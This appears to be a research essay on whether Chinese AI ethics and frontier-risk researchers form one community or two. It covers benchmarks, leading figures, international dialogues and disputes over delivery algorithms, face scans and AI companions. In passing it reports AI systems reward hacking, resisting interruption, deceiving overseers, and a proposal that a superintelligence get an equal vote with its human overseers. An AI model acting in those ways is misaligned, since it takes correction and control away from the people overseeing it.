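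- **Fundamental safety** covers privacy, illegal use, false information, physical and psychological harm, hate (including stereotyping of groups), and sexual content. It also covers autonomous agents, with tests for problems such as reward hacking and a system's willingness to let people interrupt it.
- **Extended safety** covers robots, scientific research, manipulation and flattery, the environment, and catastrophic risks such as self-replication and loss of control.
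- **Industrial safety** covers eight fields, including health care, finance, law, and employment.

The bottom layer of Tong and colleagues' benchmark, which they call the "indispensable baseline", includes four of the five problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set for the English-speaking field in 2016, alongside hate speech and privacy. They criticise earlier benchmarks for concentrating on known hazards and neglecting future ones, a familiar complaint in AI safety. However, their criticism is about what the tests cover, and they keep the known hazards in their own benchmark.

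The team tested 22 models from Chinese and American developers. Nearly all did well on ordinary content and on the industrial fields, and much worse on agents, scientific research, robots, manipulation and catastrophic risk. The team attributes this to developers having had the most time to train models against offensive content. They also think that models have partly learned to avoid forbidden words without grasping the intention behind a request. An ethics researcher might reply that fairness involves harder problems than refusing to write insults. In describing the industrial layer, the team mentions privacy, misuse, psychological harm and disinformation, but not discrimination in hiring or lending.

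The table compares this benchmark with three other Chinese lists: the 31 risks that a chatbot must be tested for before filing, Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 report on frontier risk, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey that came out in November.

| List | Discrimination or hate | Privacy | Weapons or cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
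| Filing standard | Nine kinds of discrimination | Yes | No | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ForesightSafety Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| World Internet Conference | Not among its five headings | Not among its five headings | Yes | Yes |

Chinese institutions therefore differ in which risks they combine. Only ForesightSafety Bench covers all four, although none of its 20 categories is devoted to political content.

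The World Internet Conference survey has headings for crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, effects on society such as changes in employment and education, and catastrophic risk. Its writers consider the first three the most pressing but still address the last, matching the response to the kind of harm. Frequent harms need quick containment, slow ones need monitoring, and irreversible ones need tests and limits before release. Since these responses need different work, this approach avoids much of the American argument over priorities, at least on paper, but it does not settle how much money each should get.

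Zeng Yi and Lu Enmeng of the Beijing institute co-wrote both the survey and the benchmark, so the two are not independent evidence. The two broadest lists may therefore reflect the outlook of one small group.

Work outside China also groups these risks together. Tong and colleagues cite two earlier benchmarks, AILuminate and AIR-Bench 2024, as covering bias, misinformation and dangerous weapons. They also describe a safety index by the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, as grading companies on both current harms and existential safety.

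As with TC260's framework, a shared list does not show that the same people work on both safety and ethics. The Beijing institute clearly supports both kinds of work, which is evidence against an institutional divide in this one case, but the author list does not show who did what.

### The missing study of Chinese authors

A Chinese version of Roytburg and Miller's network would show better than any benchmark whether safety and ethics researchers form separate communities, but it would have to differ from the original in several ways.

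1. **The sample.** It would need Chinese authors at international conferences as well as Chinese-language journals in both engineering and the social sciences. Either source alone would miss one of the two literatures.
2. **The labels.** Somebody would have to read the abstracts, because the keywords do not transfer. Roytburg and Miller count "trustworthy AI" and "meaningful human control" as ethics terms and "loss of control" as a safety term. TC260's principle that AI should be trustworthy and should not escape control would match both lists. Content control and ordinary cybersecurity would need classes of their own.
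3. **The names.** Many Chinese researchers share the same name once it is in Roman letters. Merging two of them would create a false link between groups, so the study would need Chinese characters, institutions or author identifiers.
4. **The ties.** A paper with 21 authors, like the one on ForesightSafety Bench, produces 210 ties, as many as 70 papers with three authors each. A few large projects could decide the result unless each paper had the same total weight.
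5. **The comparison.** The study should repeat the calculation for American authors at the same conferences, and for two Chinese fields that nobody regards as rivals.

Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so another team could add the authors' countries. Zhu published a list of the 262 coded articles, which a reader of Chinese could use to count how many discuss both privacy and the long-term future of AI, and how many authors wrote about only one of these topics.

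## People who work on both ethics and frontier risk, and people who work on one

Without a map of Chinese co-authors, the careers of leading figures are the next best evidence on whether the same people work on both ethics and frontier risk. But a writer who already expects to find one community or two can select careers to fit, by including or leaving out the professors who sit on many committees.

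Each of the nine people in the table has held a senior post in a university, research institute or company. Each has also either taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, or helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Other Chinese participants meet both criteria too, and the table lists only some of the best-known.

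| Person | Post | Link to the two bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Dean, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Association |
| Xue Lan | Dean, Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University | Both |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's centre for international security; former vice foreign minister | Both |
| Andrew Yao | Head of Tsinghua's College of AI; Turing Award winner | Both |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Dialogues |
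| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Dialogues |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman, BAAI | Dialogues |
| Zhou Bowen | Director, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Dialogues |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu; professor at Tsinghua | Dialogues |

This rule favours people who worry about frontier risk, because both bodies exist mainly to discuss it. It can show how many of these people also work on ethics, but not how many ethicists also work on frontier risk. The contributors to Fudan University's 2026 report on superintelligence, together with lawyers and sociologists who study present harms, are a better group for answering the second question.

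### Zeng Yi and Xue Lan

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who studies brain-inspired AI, helped to draft the Beijing AI Principles. BAAI, a non-profit research institute, released them in May 2019 with several universities and companies. The 15 short principles call for developers to make systems as fair as possible and reduce discrimination. They also call for caution about applications that could greatly affect employment and for continuous research on the risks of superintelligence.

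Of the nine, Zeng is the clearest case of someone who works on both ethics and safety, and his later positions also cover both. A World Internet Conference (2025) list of the leaders of one of its AI groups gives him two Chinese titles, director of a research centre for AI ethics and governance and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His institute's ForesightSafety Bench tests models for both hate speech and self-replication.

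Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance and is a counsellor to the State Council, according to his biography at Schwarzman College. The committee issued the 2021 ethical norms, which cover human control as well as fairness.

His record on frontier risk is just as substantial. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that he signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues. He also co-wrote the *Science* article on extreme AI risks that CAICT cited, and led the drafting of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good.

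Xue has worked on ethics mostly as a committee chairman. Chairing a committee that condemns biased algorithms doesn't show that he has studied them, and other members may have written those passages. His roles are still good evidence that ethics and safety don't have separate institutions, since he led the state's main ethics committee for AI and also joined foreign scientists in warning about loss of control.

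### The Fudan report on superintelligence

The report on superintelligence from Fudan's institute for science and technology ethics goes further than either man's work in trying to fit bias, privacy and loss of control into a single ethical theory. The English edition is Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The lead author, Yang Qingfeng, is a philosopher of technology whose team published an earlier report on superintelligence in April 2025. Yang, Chen and colleagues write that MIIT's ethics review measures made practical proposals more urgent.

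The Chinese edition defines AI ethics as the moral principles people follow, and the value judgements they rely on, when dealing with AI 安全 and risk. This makes ethics a way of handling 安全 problems, so a philosopher who accepts the definition has no reason to regard loss of control as outside their field.

Yang and colleagues begin with a weakness of ethics: it cannot force anybody to comply. Governments, institutions and engineers have tried to make up for this by turning principles into laws, organisational rules and code. Yang and colleagues think these remedies, which treat AI as a tool, will therefore fail against superintelligence.

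One approach to ethics that Yang and colleagues review sorts problems by how capable a system is. Narrow systems raise problems of bias, opacity and privacy. Systems with roughly human abilities may pursue the wrong goals and act more independently. With superintelligence, people may be unable to keep overall control. The two American camps study opposite ends of this scale. Another approach focuses on who controls data and computing power, and who gains and loses from automation. Critics of the 2023 pause letter wanted people to focus on these issues. Yang and colleagues find this approach useful and are still concerned about superintelligence.

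Yang and colleagues criticise safety researchers for underestimating how different superintelligence would be, whereas American critics said that safety researchers took it too seriously. Yang and colleagues object to the usual method of identifying a risk, measuring it and then managing it, and one of their examples is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they attribute to Concordia AI. They accept that its yellow and red lines work for ordinary AI, but believe that the method fails for more capable systems because nobody can assign probabilities to their behaviour. In their glossary they mention the view that superintelligence is only rhetoric or propaganda, but say that it is becoming a real outcome of scientific development.

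Their alternative is "spherical risk", a term based on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that people live inside shared spaces, from the bond between mother and child to the nation. In their view, conversations with AI create new shared spaces that can change the person inside them. Their example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and killed himself two months later. Yang and colleagues recount what the chatbot did as fact, although his father is suing Google over the same events. They describe Gavalas as being in a "bubble" with a partner that could not take on a partner's duties. They use this present harm to explain the danger of systems that do not yet exist.

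They propose "intelligent contracts" between people and machines, which differ from blockchain "smart contracts", programs that execute automatically. They draw on the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon's account of blame, in which blame responds to a breach of what people in a relationship owe one another. A system that discriminates, invades someone's privacy or causes a catastrophe through loss of control would in each case break the same kind of agreement, and the public should be entitled to blame the system as well as its owners, developers and operators.

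The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. The system watches its interactions for signs of a moral problem.
2. It compares its own predictions with those of a reference model. Suppose it gives the next word a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.9. Their losses (the negative logarithms of these probabilities) are about 0.69 and 0.11, a gap of 0.58. The system adds up these gaps over the whole text, and the running total is its measure of "moral friction".
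3. If the total passes a threshold, the system marks the conflicting instructions, such as "save lives" and "protect privacy", as both valid, and suspends its decision.
4. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides.
5. The decision becomes a new rule for the system.

The system is meant to catch more than 90% of moral conflicts, but prediction error is a doubtful way to find them. A model trained on decades of biased lending decisions might predict the next one perfectly and report no friction, while an unusual poem could set off a false alarm. A system trying to deceive its overseers would also have a strong reason not to suspend itself.

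The committee has the final say over the system, but in the later chapters a superintelligent system has the same vote as a human when the parties revise the contract. Yang and colleagues argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to obey commands from people weaker than itself. If they are right, it is hard to see why a superintelligence would obey the committee.

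The authors also classify ethical problems by their effect on innovation, and say that the ultimate purpose is to make the country strong in science and technology. They list justice and the digital divide as problems that hold innovation back and that engineers cannot solve by writing code. They list privacy and value alignment as problems that engineering can largely deal with. Most frontier-risk researchers would object, since they regard alignment as the hard unsolved problem. An author can discuss both subjects at length and still not share the assumptions of people who specialise in one of them.

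The 12 members of the writing team are mostly philosophers and students of philosophy. Their listed fields include medieval philosophy, logic, medical ethics and feminist philosophy of technology, and none of them lists the testing or control of advanced models. The 11 advisers come from a wider range of fields. Zhang Ping, a law professor, directs Peking University's centre for AI 安全 and governance, and Fan Kefeng, an engineer who works on standards, is secretary-general of a cybersecurity industry alliance. So at least two people with 安全 posts advised on an ethics report, though an adviser may do no more than read a draft.

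None of these 23 people is among the nine in the table. The Fudan team cites Zhou Bowen on how soon human-level AI may arrive, and also cites the research on AI safety as a public good. So the philosophers read the scientists' work, but these citations are not evidence that the scientists read theirs.

### People nearer to frontier risk

Andrew Yao gives the starkest warnings. He told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names him, Xue and Zeng as leaders of the association who have expressed concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. MIRI is an American institute that campaigns on this danger and has an interest in finding Chinese allies, but Yao's speech supports its description of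 him. He is a theoretical computer scientist and does not appear to have published on discrimination or labour.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive, helped convene the first International Dialogue. In November 2023 he proposed that 10% of capital for AI go to safety, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). Yao and Xue joined an international call that month for a third of research funding to go to safety.

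Huang Tiejun was writing about machines that surpass the human brain as early as 2015. He hoped a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but left open whether it would be an angel or a devil. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his later work. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on countermeasures against the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across many fields. They named three sources of risk: uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine consciousness. Logogram finds parts of the paper confused, for example in treating consciousness as both a useful way of learning and a cause of escape.

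Huang signed the 2023 pause letter. He has since said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, which suggests that he now trusts defences more than delay. He also distinguishes sudden dangers, like the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, like pollution from chemical fertiliser, and counts the spread of low-quality AI text as gradual. The spread of such text is a present harm, but mentioning it in passing is not work on ethics.

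Zhou Bowen came to the subject more recently. He argues for an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Logogram credits him with backing this with resources, since Shanghai AI Laboratory has one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers. It says that BAAI, which Huang chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. Singer and colleagues, however, include BAAI among the institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluations. Both judgements could be right if BAAI mainly tests models and does little other safety research.

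The organisation Concordia AI links many of these people. Besides surveying Chinese safety research, it worked with Zhou's laboratory on the framework that Yang and colleagues criticise. Its senior programme manager, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit.

Concordia AI works mostly on frontier risk, but its founder, Brian Tse, also meets ethicists. Wendell Wallach, who hosted *The State of AI Safety in China*, a 2024 podcast about the survey, said he had known Tse for many years from "different AI ethics and safety forums" in China and abroad.

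### Lawyers and sociologists who study present harms

Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, is probably the best-known Chinese academic critic of facial recognition. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a study in 2019 of how algorithms direct the work of food-delivery couriers. Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University leads a Ministry of Education project on the philosophy of data ethics. None of the three works mainly on loss of control, though Yan advised the Fudan team.

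These scholars' absence from the table is weak evidence of a divide, since organizers of a meeting on catastrophic risk have little reason to invite an expert on couriers' working hours. A better test would be whether frontier-risk researchers appear at events on facial recognition or platform work.

Lao and five of the nine people in the table (Xue, Fu, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Tang) have posts at Tsinghua. Sharing an employer makes it easy for them to meet but does not show that they do, because a law school and a computer science institute at a large university may have almost no contact.

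Some lawyers work on both subjects, as Zhang Linghan's group did in the Scholars' Draft. Zhang Ping's post at Peking University is in 安全, and her concerns in the Fudan report include who should pay when several AI agents cause harm together. Working on both may be easier for lawyers than for engineers, because rules on liability and evidence apply to both biased loan decisions and runaway agents.

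### Where they meet

The International Dialogues are the closest thing to a club for frontier-risk researchers. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and two foreign computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, convened the first in October 2023, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). There have been at least five:

- The first, in England, called for coordinated action on safety research and governance.
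- At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants called for red lines in AI development. Huang, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue were there, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports.
- The third took place in Venice in September 2024. Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) sums up its message as AI safety being a "global public good". Tang Jie signed, according to the list of signatories in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.
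- The fourth, in Shanghai, dealt with deception by AI systems, and Zhou Bowen and Fu Ying attended. The account is IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.
- The fifth, in London, dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

These themes do not include discrimination, privacy or work. The series is good evidence that China has a recognisable group of senior people concerned with frontier risk who meet regularly and sign joint statements, but not that they oppose anyone else in China.

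The China AI Safety and Development Association began in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues describe it as a network of existing bodies whose main job is to represent China abroad. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, an institute under MIIT that has done little on AI safety. They suggest the institute may be there to speak for industry. "Safety" comes first in the association's English name and "development" in its Chinese one, perhaps because the founders wanted to emphasize different things to foreign and domestic audiences.

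At the launch the association published six proposals, including one to set early warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also wanted countries to cooperate against disinformation and terrorist use of AI, and to help poorer countries build their ability to govern the technology. The proposals do not mention discrimination, privacy or jobs, and the word 伦理 does not appear in the Chinese text. The association therefore gives more weight to frontier risk than TC260's framework does, although some of its members, such as CAICT, also publish on present harms.

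Singer and colleagues write that before the launch, in 2024, several groups seemed to be bidding to become China's AI safety institute, and that new institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June. Because of the network structure, the government did not have to choose a winner. The contest seems to have been over who would represent China, not between safety and ethics.

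The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation that meets yearly in Wuzhen, brings together a wider range of people. Its AI committee started in November 2024 with over 170 members from research institutes, companies and professional associations, according to China Daily (2024). At its seminar in Beijing in July 2026, an executive from the social media company Weibo warned about AI's effect on social trust and public opinion. A scientist from the security company 360 said his team had found 23 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an AI agent, and similar products. Global Times reports that Zeng also spoke, about how unevenly prepared countries are. Such seminars introduce people to one another, but attending one together is a much weaker tie than writing a paper together.

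### How many span both

Two of the nine, Zeng and Xue, have clear records on both subjects. They are central figures, since both sit on the national committee on AI governance. The other seven focus mainly on frontier risk, though Fu comes to it through diplomacy, and Zhang Hongjiang and Tang have thinner public records.

Looser criteria would count more people as working on both. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, warned about biased algorithms and deepfakes and said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of machines that were still unintelligent. He meant that neural networks are unreliable, not that they might seize power, so whether he works on both depends on how one defines loss of control. Lee Kai-Fu, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, had mostly discussed deepfakes and bias, according to Sixth Tone, before he proposed in late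 2023 that at least a fifth of AI researchers work on safety.

A fairer count would start from a list compiled without AI safety in mind. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* describes the 27 people the science ministry chose in November 2017 to advise on AI plans. Someone could read everything they have published since then and count how many took up ethics, frontier risk, both or neither.

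Even a complete count would show what people signed or published, not how they spent their time. Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety mainly to join a class of visionaries, and is more suspicious when their interest is recent and has little substance. Experts also tend not to voice opinions that conflict with the Party's. A scholar who thinks the police use too much facial recognition may therefore publish on superintelligence instead, and her publications would reflect what she could write about most freely.

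Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who tries to make the internal workings of AI models easier to understand, told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety. This was partly because he could not get enough funding, especially from industry. He also said that researchers needed to know such work would not hold their careers back. A database of careers would probably list him as a safety researcher, although he spent most of his time on other work.

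## Public controversies over algorithms, and opinion surveys

Open antagonism is easier to find in public controversies than in publications or committee seats, because angry critics usually name whoever they blame. Four Chinese disputes have concerned algorithms already in use: the software that directs food couriers, prices that vary by customer, face scanners, and AI companions. Later, in September 2026, American researchers' warnings about human extinction prompted many Chinese officials and writers to comment on catastrophe.

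### Food delivery riders

On 8 September 2020 the state-owned magazine 人物 (*Renwu*, "People") published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", based on six months of research. Chuang (2020), a left-wing collective that writes about China, translated the article and reports 3.16 million views through a single Weibo link.

The riders complained about their deadlines. Meituan and Ele.me, the two dominant platforms, use software that assigns orders in batches and sets a time limit for each. A former Meituan station manager said the limit for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Late riders got bad reviews and lower pay, and could lose their jobs, so many sped, ran red lights and rode against traffic. Sun Ping, the sociologist who studies couriers, called this an "inverse algorithm" (逆算法), a way of working that the system had forced on them.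 The platforms also used riders' data to refine the software, so riders who broke traffic laws to arrive on time may have helped justify shorter deadlines.

The magazine 人物 cites police figures showing that in Shanghai in the first half of 2017, a delivery rider died or was injured every two and a half days on average. Sina Online's commentary *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) said that fast delivery reduced riders' rights (权益) and pedestrians' 安全, which here means physical safety on the road. Riders talked mainly about pay, penalties and deadlines. Labour scholars later took up the magazine's phrase to discuss how platforms control workers.

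Both companies responded quickly. Ele.me let customers volunteer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which many people criticised as shifting responsibility onto customers. Meituan announced eight minutes of flexibility and said it would extend deadlines or stop taking orders in bad weather. Riders pointed out that Meituan had not fixed other faults, such as unrealistic directions.

In November the CAC urged technology companies not to let consumers become "prisoners to algorithms". Chuang notes that this echoed the magazine's framing, though the magazine had written mostly about workers.

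### Prices that vary by customer, and the 2022 rules

Chinese internet users call price discrimination by platforms 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". They complain that platforms learn how much loyal customers will pay and charge them more than newcomers. The critics were mostly consumers, who spoke of fairness and being cheated. Scholars also discussed the practice as an ethical issue, and it was one of the main examples of inequality in the articles that Zhu reviewed.

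The state responded with rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. According to Han Kun, platforms may not use a customer's preferences or buying habits to impose "unreasonable" differences in price or other terms. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies must explain the basic logic behind them. Article 20 requires platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when designing the software that allocates orders and sets rewards and penalties.

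The ban on price discrimination is hard to enforce. Suppose a woman who books a hotel every month sees 460 yuan, while her colleague, using a new account, sees 400 for the same room. The platform can say that the difference is a coupon for new customers, which most people would accept as reasonable. To show otherwise, she would need to know what data the software used to set her price, and only the platform has those records.

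The phrase "unreasonable differential treatment" has since spread beyond shopping. Both of the scholars' draft AI laws use it for discrimination in general. Part of the Chinese legal vocabulary for biased algorithms therefore resembles that of consumer complaints about prices, whereas American work on algorithmic bias has concentrated on race and sex.

These rules also require a 安全 assessment of algorithms that can mobilise society. They therefore cover both couriers' rest breaks and the risk of crowds gathering in the street, although the people who complained about the first had little to do with those who worried about the second.

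### Facial recognition

In 2019 Guo Bing, who teaches law in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park that had switched entry for annual-pass holders from fingerprints to face scans. In November 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him about 1,000 yuan, and an appeal court later ordered it to delete his fingerprints too. The judgment rested largely on his contract with the park, so it did not settle when a business may demand a face scan. The case became famous because very few people had taken a company to court over face scans.

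In 2019 Lao Dongyan, a criminal law scholar at Tsinghua, criticised a plan to sort Beijing subway passengers by face at security checks, and in 2020 she objected when her housing compound wanted face scans at the entrance. She wrote about privacy, consent and the lack of a legal basis. The Chinese term for a security check, 安检, is short for 安全检查, so in the subway dispute 安全 was the justification for the system she criticised.

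In July 2021 the Supreme People's Court told judges that property managers may not make face scans the only way into a building. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force from that November, treats facial data as sensitive and requires separate consent for it. In 2025 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules specifically on facial recognition, titled as measures for 安全 management. Under these rules, a company generally can't make a face scan the only option if another method would do.

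So Lao had argued against a practice that the authorities justified by 安全, and the government then limited such practices in the name of 安全. Lao and Guo had a clear opponent in each case (a park, a subway operator, a property manager), and none of these opponents had anything to do with research on advanced AI.

### AI companions

The rules on humanlike AI services are the newest of the four responses and the hardest to trace to a Chinese complainant. Five departments issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm Han Kun's other commentary, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), connects the ban on encouraging suicide to tragedies involving chatbots around the world but mentions no Chinese case. CAICT had also used a foreign case to illustrate emotional dependence. Officials seem to have acted mainly on foreign examples and expert advice, though Chinese parents may well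 have complained too.

The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking for continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are outside them if they do not involve such interaction. Han Kun picks out three prohibitions:

- A service may not encourage or glorify suicide or self-harm, or abuse its users verbally.
- It may not flatter users excessively, or lead them into dependence that damages their real relationships.
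- It may not manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions, such as a purchase that harms their interests.

Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18, and need a guardian's consent to provide other humanlike services to children under 14. A service that detects extreme distress must try to calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If someone's life is in danger, the company must intervene and, where necessary, contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies also need separate consent to train models on these conversations. Han Kun observes that the industry had commonly trained on them unless users opted out.

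A company must do a 安全 assessment when it launches such a service or changes it substantially, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. MIIT also regards emotional dependence as an ethical risk. According to Han Kun, the service may need expert re-review under the ethics measures unless the company's filing already covers ethics.

This is the only one of the four disputes in which 伦理 has been a main term, and officials were the ones using it. The couriers, shoppers and lawyers spoke mostly of deadlines, fairness, rights and consent. Regulators then turned many of the complaints into duties that include 安全 assessments, partly because the CAC is in charge of most of these rules and is responsible for 安全. Someone who campaigns for couriers may therefore have helped to produce a 安全 rule without thinking of herself as working on 安全 or as a colleague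 of people who study loss of control.

### Chinese reactions to the warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

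Chinese media at first mostly relayed the warnings. In the version translated in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), *Global Times* passed on an Axios report with little comment. Some outlets took the warnings seriously. In *AI十年内会杀死全人类？* (2026), the technology outlet 字母榜 pointed out that Coxon had worked on pre-training, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. It compared safety researchers to people who work on the brakes, and found it striking that someone who had worked on the accelerator now wanted to stop. In *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026), the technology site 爱范儿 counted seven insiders who had made alarming remarks in four days, and noted that Coxon had given up shares by leaving about two months before they vested.

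The sceptics had different reasons for doubt, and one was money. On 19 September 爱范儿 returned to the subject in *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), which relayed a claim by the American blogger Kevin Bass that the people raising the alarm also receive the budgets and powers to respond to it. The site clearly found the theory appealing, and added that ordinary people gain little from worrying, since they would lose out whether AI replaced them or the bubble burst.

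凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reported a milder version from editors at the American site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec suggested that stories of models breaking out of their limits also work as a boast, since nobody fears losing control of a weak model. Anthony Ha worried that talk of extinction could draw attention away from jobs, energy use and the climate. Critics of the pause letter made almost exactly the same point in 2023. However, 凤凰网科技 presented it as an American's opinion and did not apply it to anyone in China.

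Official criticism was mainly about the United States. Reuters' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports that Amodei had also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to act against Chinese laboratories that allegedly train their models on the output of American ones, and that *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily* wrote of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared the proposed cooperation between American firms to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" at a press briefing on 14 September. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about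 its AI development* (2026) likewise presents the ministry's remarks as a response to Amodei's call to curb China.

In these statements, Beijing objected to who was proposing the remedy and what it would do to China, but it did not deny the risk and was willing to use it as an argument for including China. *Global Times* argued in the same editorial that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control". The day after his remark about fearmongering, Guo said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat. He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

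Two commentators quoted by *Global Times* expanded on the point about motives in ANI's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*. Xiang Ligang, who writes about technology policy, complained that Amodei says he needs China's cooperation but also wants to widen America's lead over it. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that an AI company gains from describing its product as decisive for civilisation, because this makes the company look like strategic infrastructure, which raises its value and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. Liu is an AI researcher attacking frontier-risk talk as self-interested, so his argument is the closest example here to the American quarrel. But he was talking about "certain US AI industry insiders", and his complaint was about geopolitics and company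 valuations. He did not say that talk of frontier risks took attention away from couriers or people whom software had discriminated against.

Chinese writers have also criticised accelerationism, broadly the belief that technological change should go faster. Cowhig's site carries translations of a Chinese Marxist critique of accelerationism and of a 2025 article by Chinese researchers on accelerationism in the American technology industry. Chinese attacks on American "ideology" are therefore not always aimed at people who want AI to slow down.

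Other people find the danger remote. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, a Turkish summary of the same report, cites Jie Cai, who until recently studied human–computer interaction and AI safety at Tsinghua. Cai said that most people in the local industry dismiss the possibility that AI will escape control because they think the technology is at an early stage. The summary also cites a Chinese blogger who compared Western fears to *Frankenstein* and said that Chinese culture has no tradition of such stories.

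Liang Fang, who heads safety and governance work at Concordia AI, said that Chinese culture treats people as part of nature and so sees AI more as a companion than as an existential threat. The remark is surprisingly relaxed for a group that works mostly on frontier risk, but it may have described other people's attitudes, and the quotation has been translated at least once. Some people in that culture do worry, as Andrew Yao's warnings show.

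Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen Yixin's article on the six risks, published the same week, does not mention human extinction. According to CNA, Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies, while China has not proposed this and relies on standards, assessments and outside testing.

### Whether critics name Chinese frontier-risk researchers

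None of the people quoted above attacked Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao or any other Chinese scientist who has warned about catastrophe. They named Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Anthropic. In the disputes over couriers and face scans, critics named companies and the people who run buildings.

This is only weak evidence that no such attack exists. The September articles were replies to Americans, so Chinese scientists had little reason to appear in them. Chinese academics also argue on WeChat, in lectures and in private, where foreign journalists rarely follow, and censors delete some of what they post. (The magazine that investigated the couriers had published an interview with a Wuhan doctor in March 2020 that disappeared within hours.)

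A proper search would start with Lao, Sun and other well-known critics of present harms, who are the most likely to complain. It would check everything they have published since May 2023, when Zeng signed the statement on extinction, for any mention of him, Yao or the International Dialogues, and look hardest at the weeks after a dramatic warning, such as Yao's speech in July 2024. If a sociologist had asked on Weibo why professors were discussing superintelligence when couriers were dying, that would be the Chinese counterpart of the March 2023 reply. A single clear example would matter more than many articles that leave the subject out.

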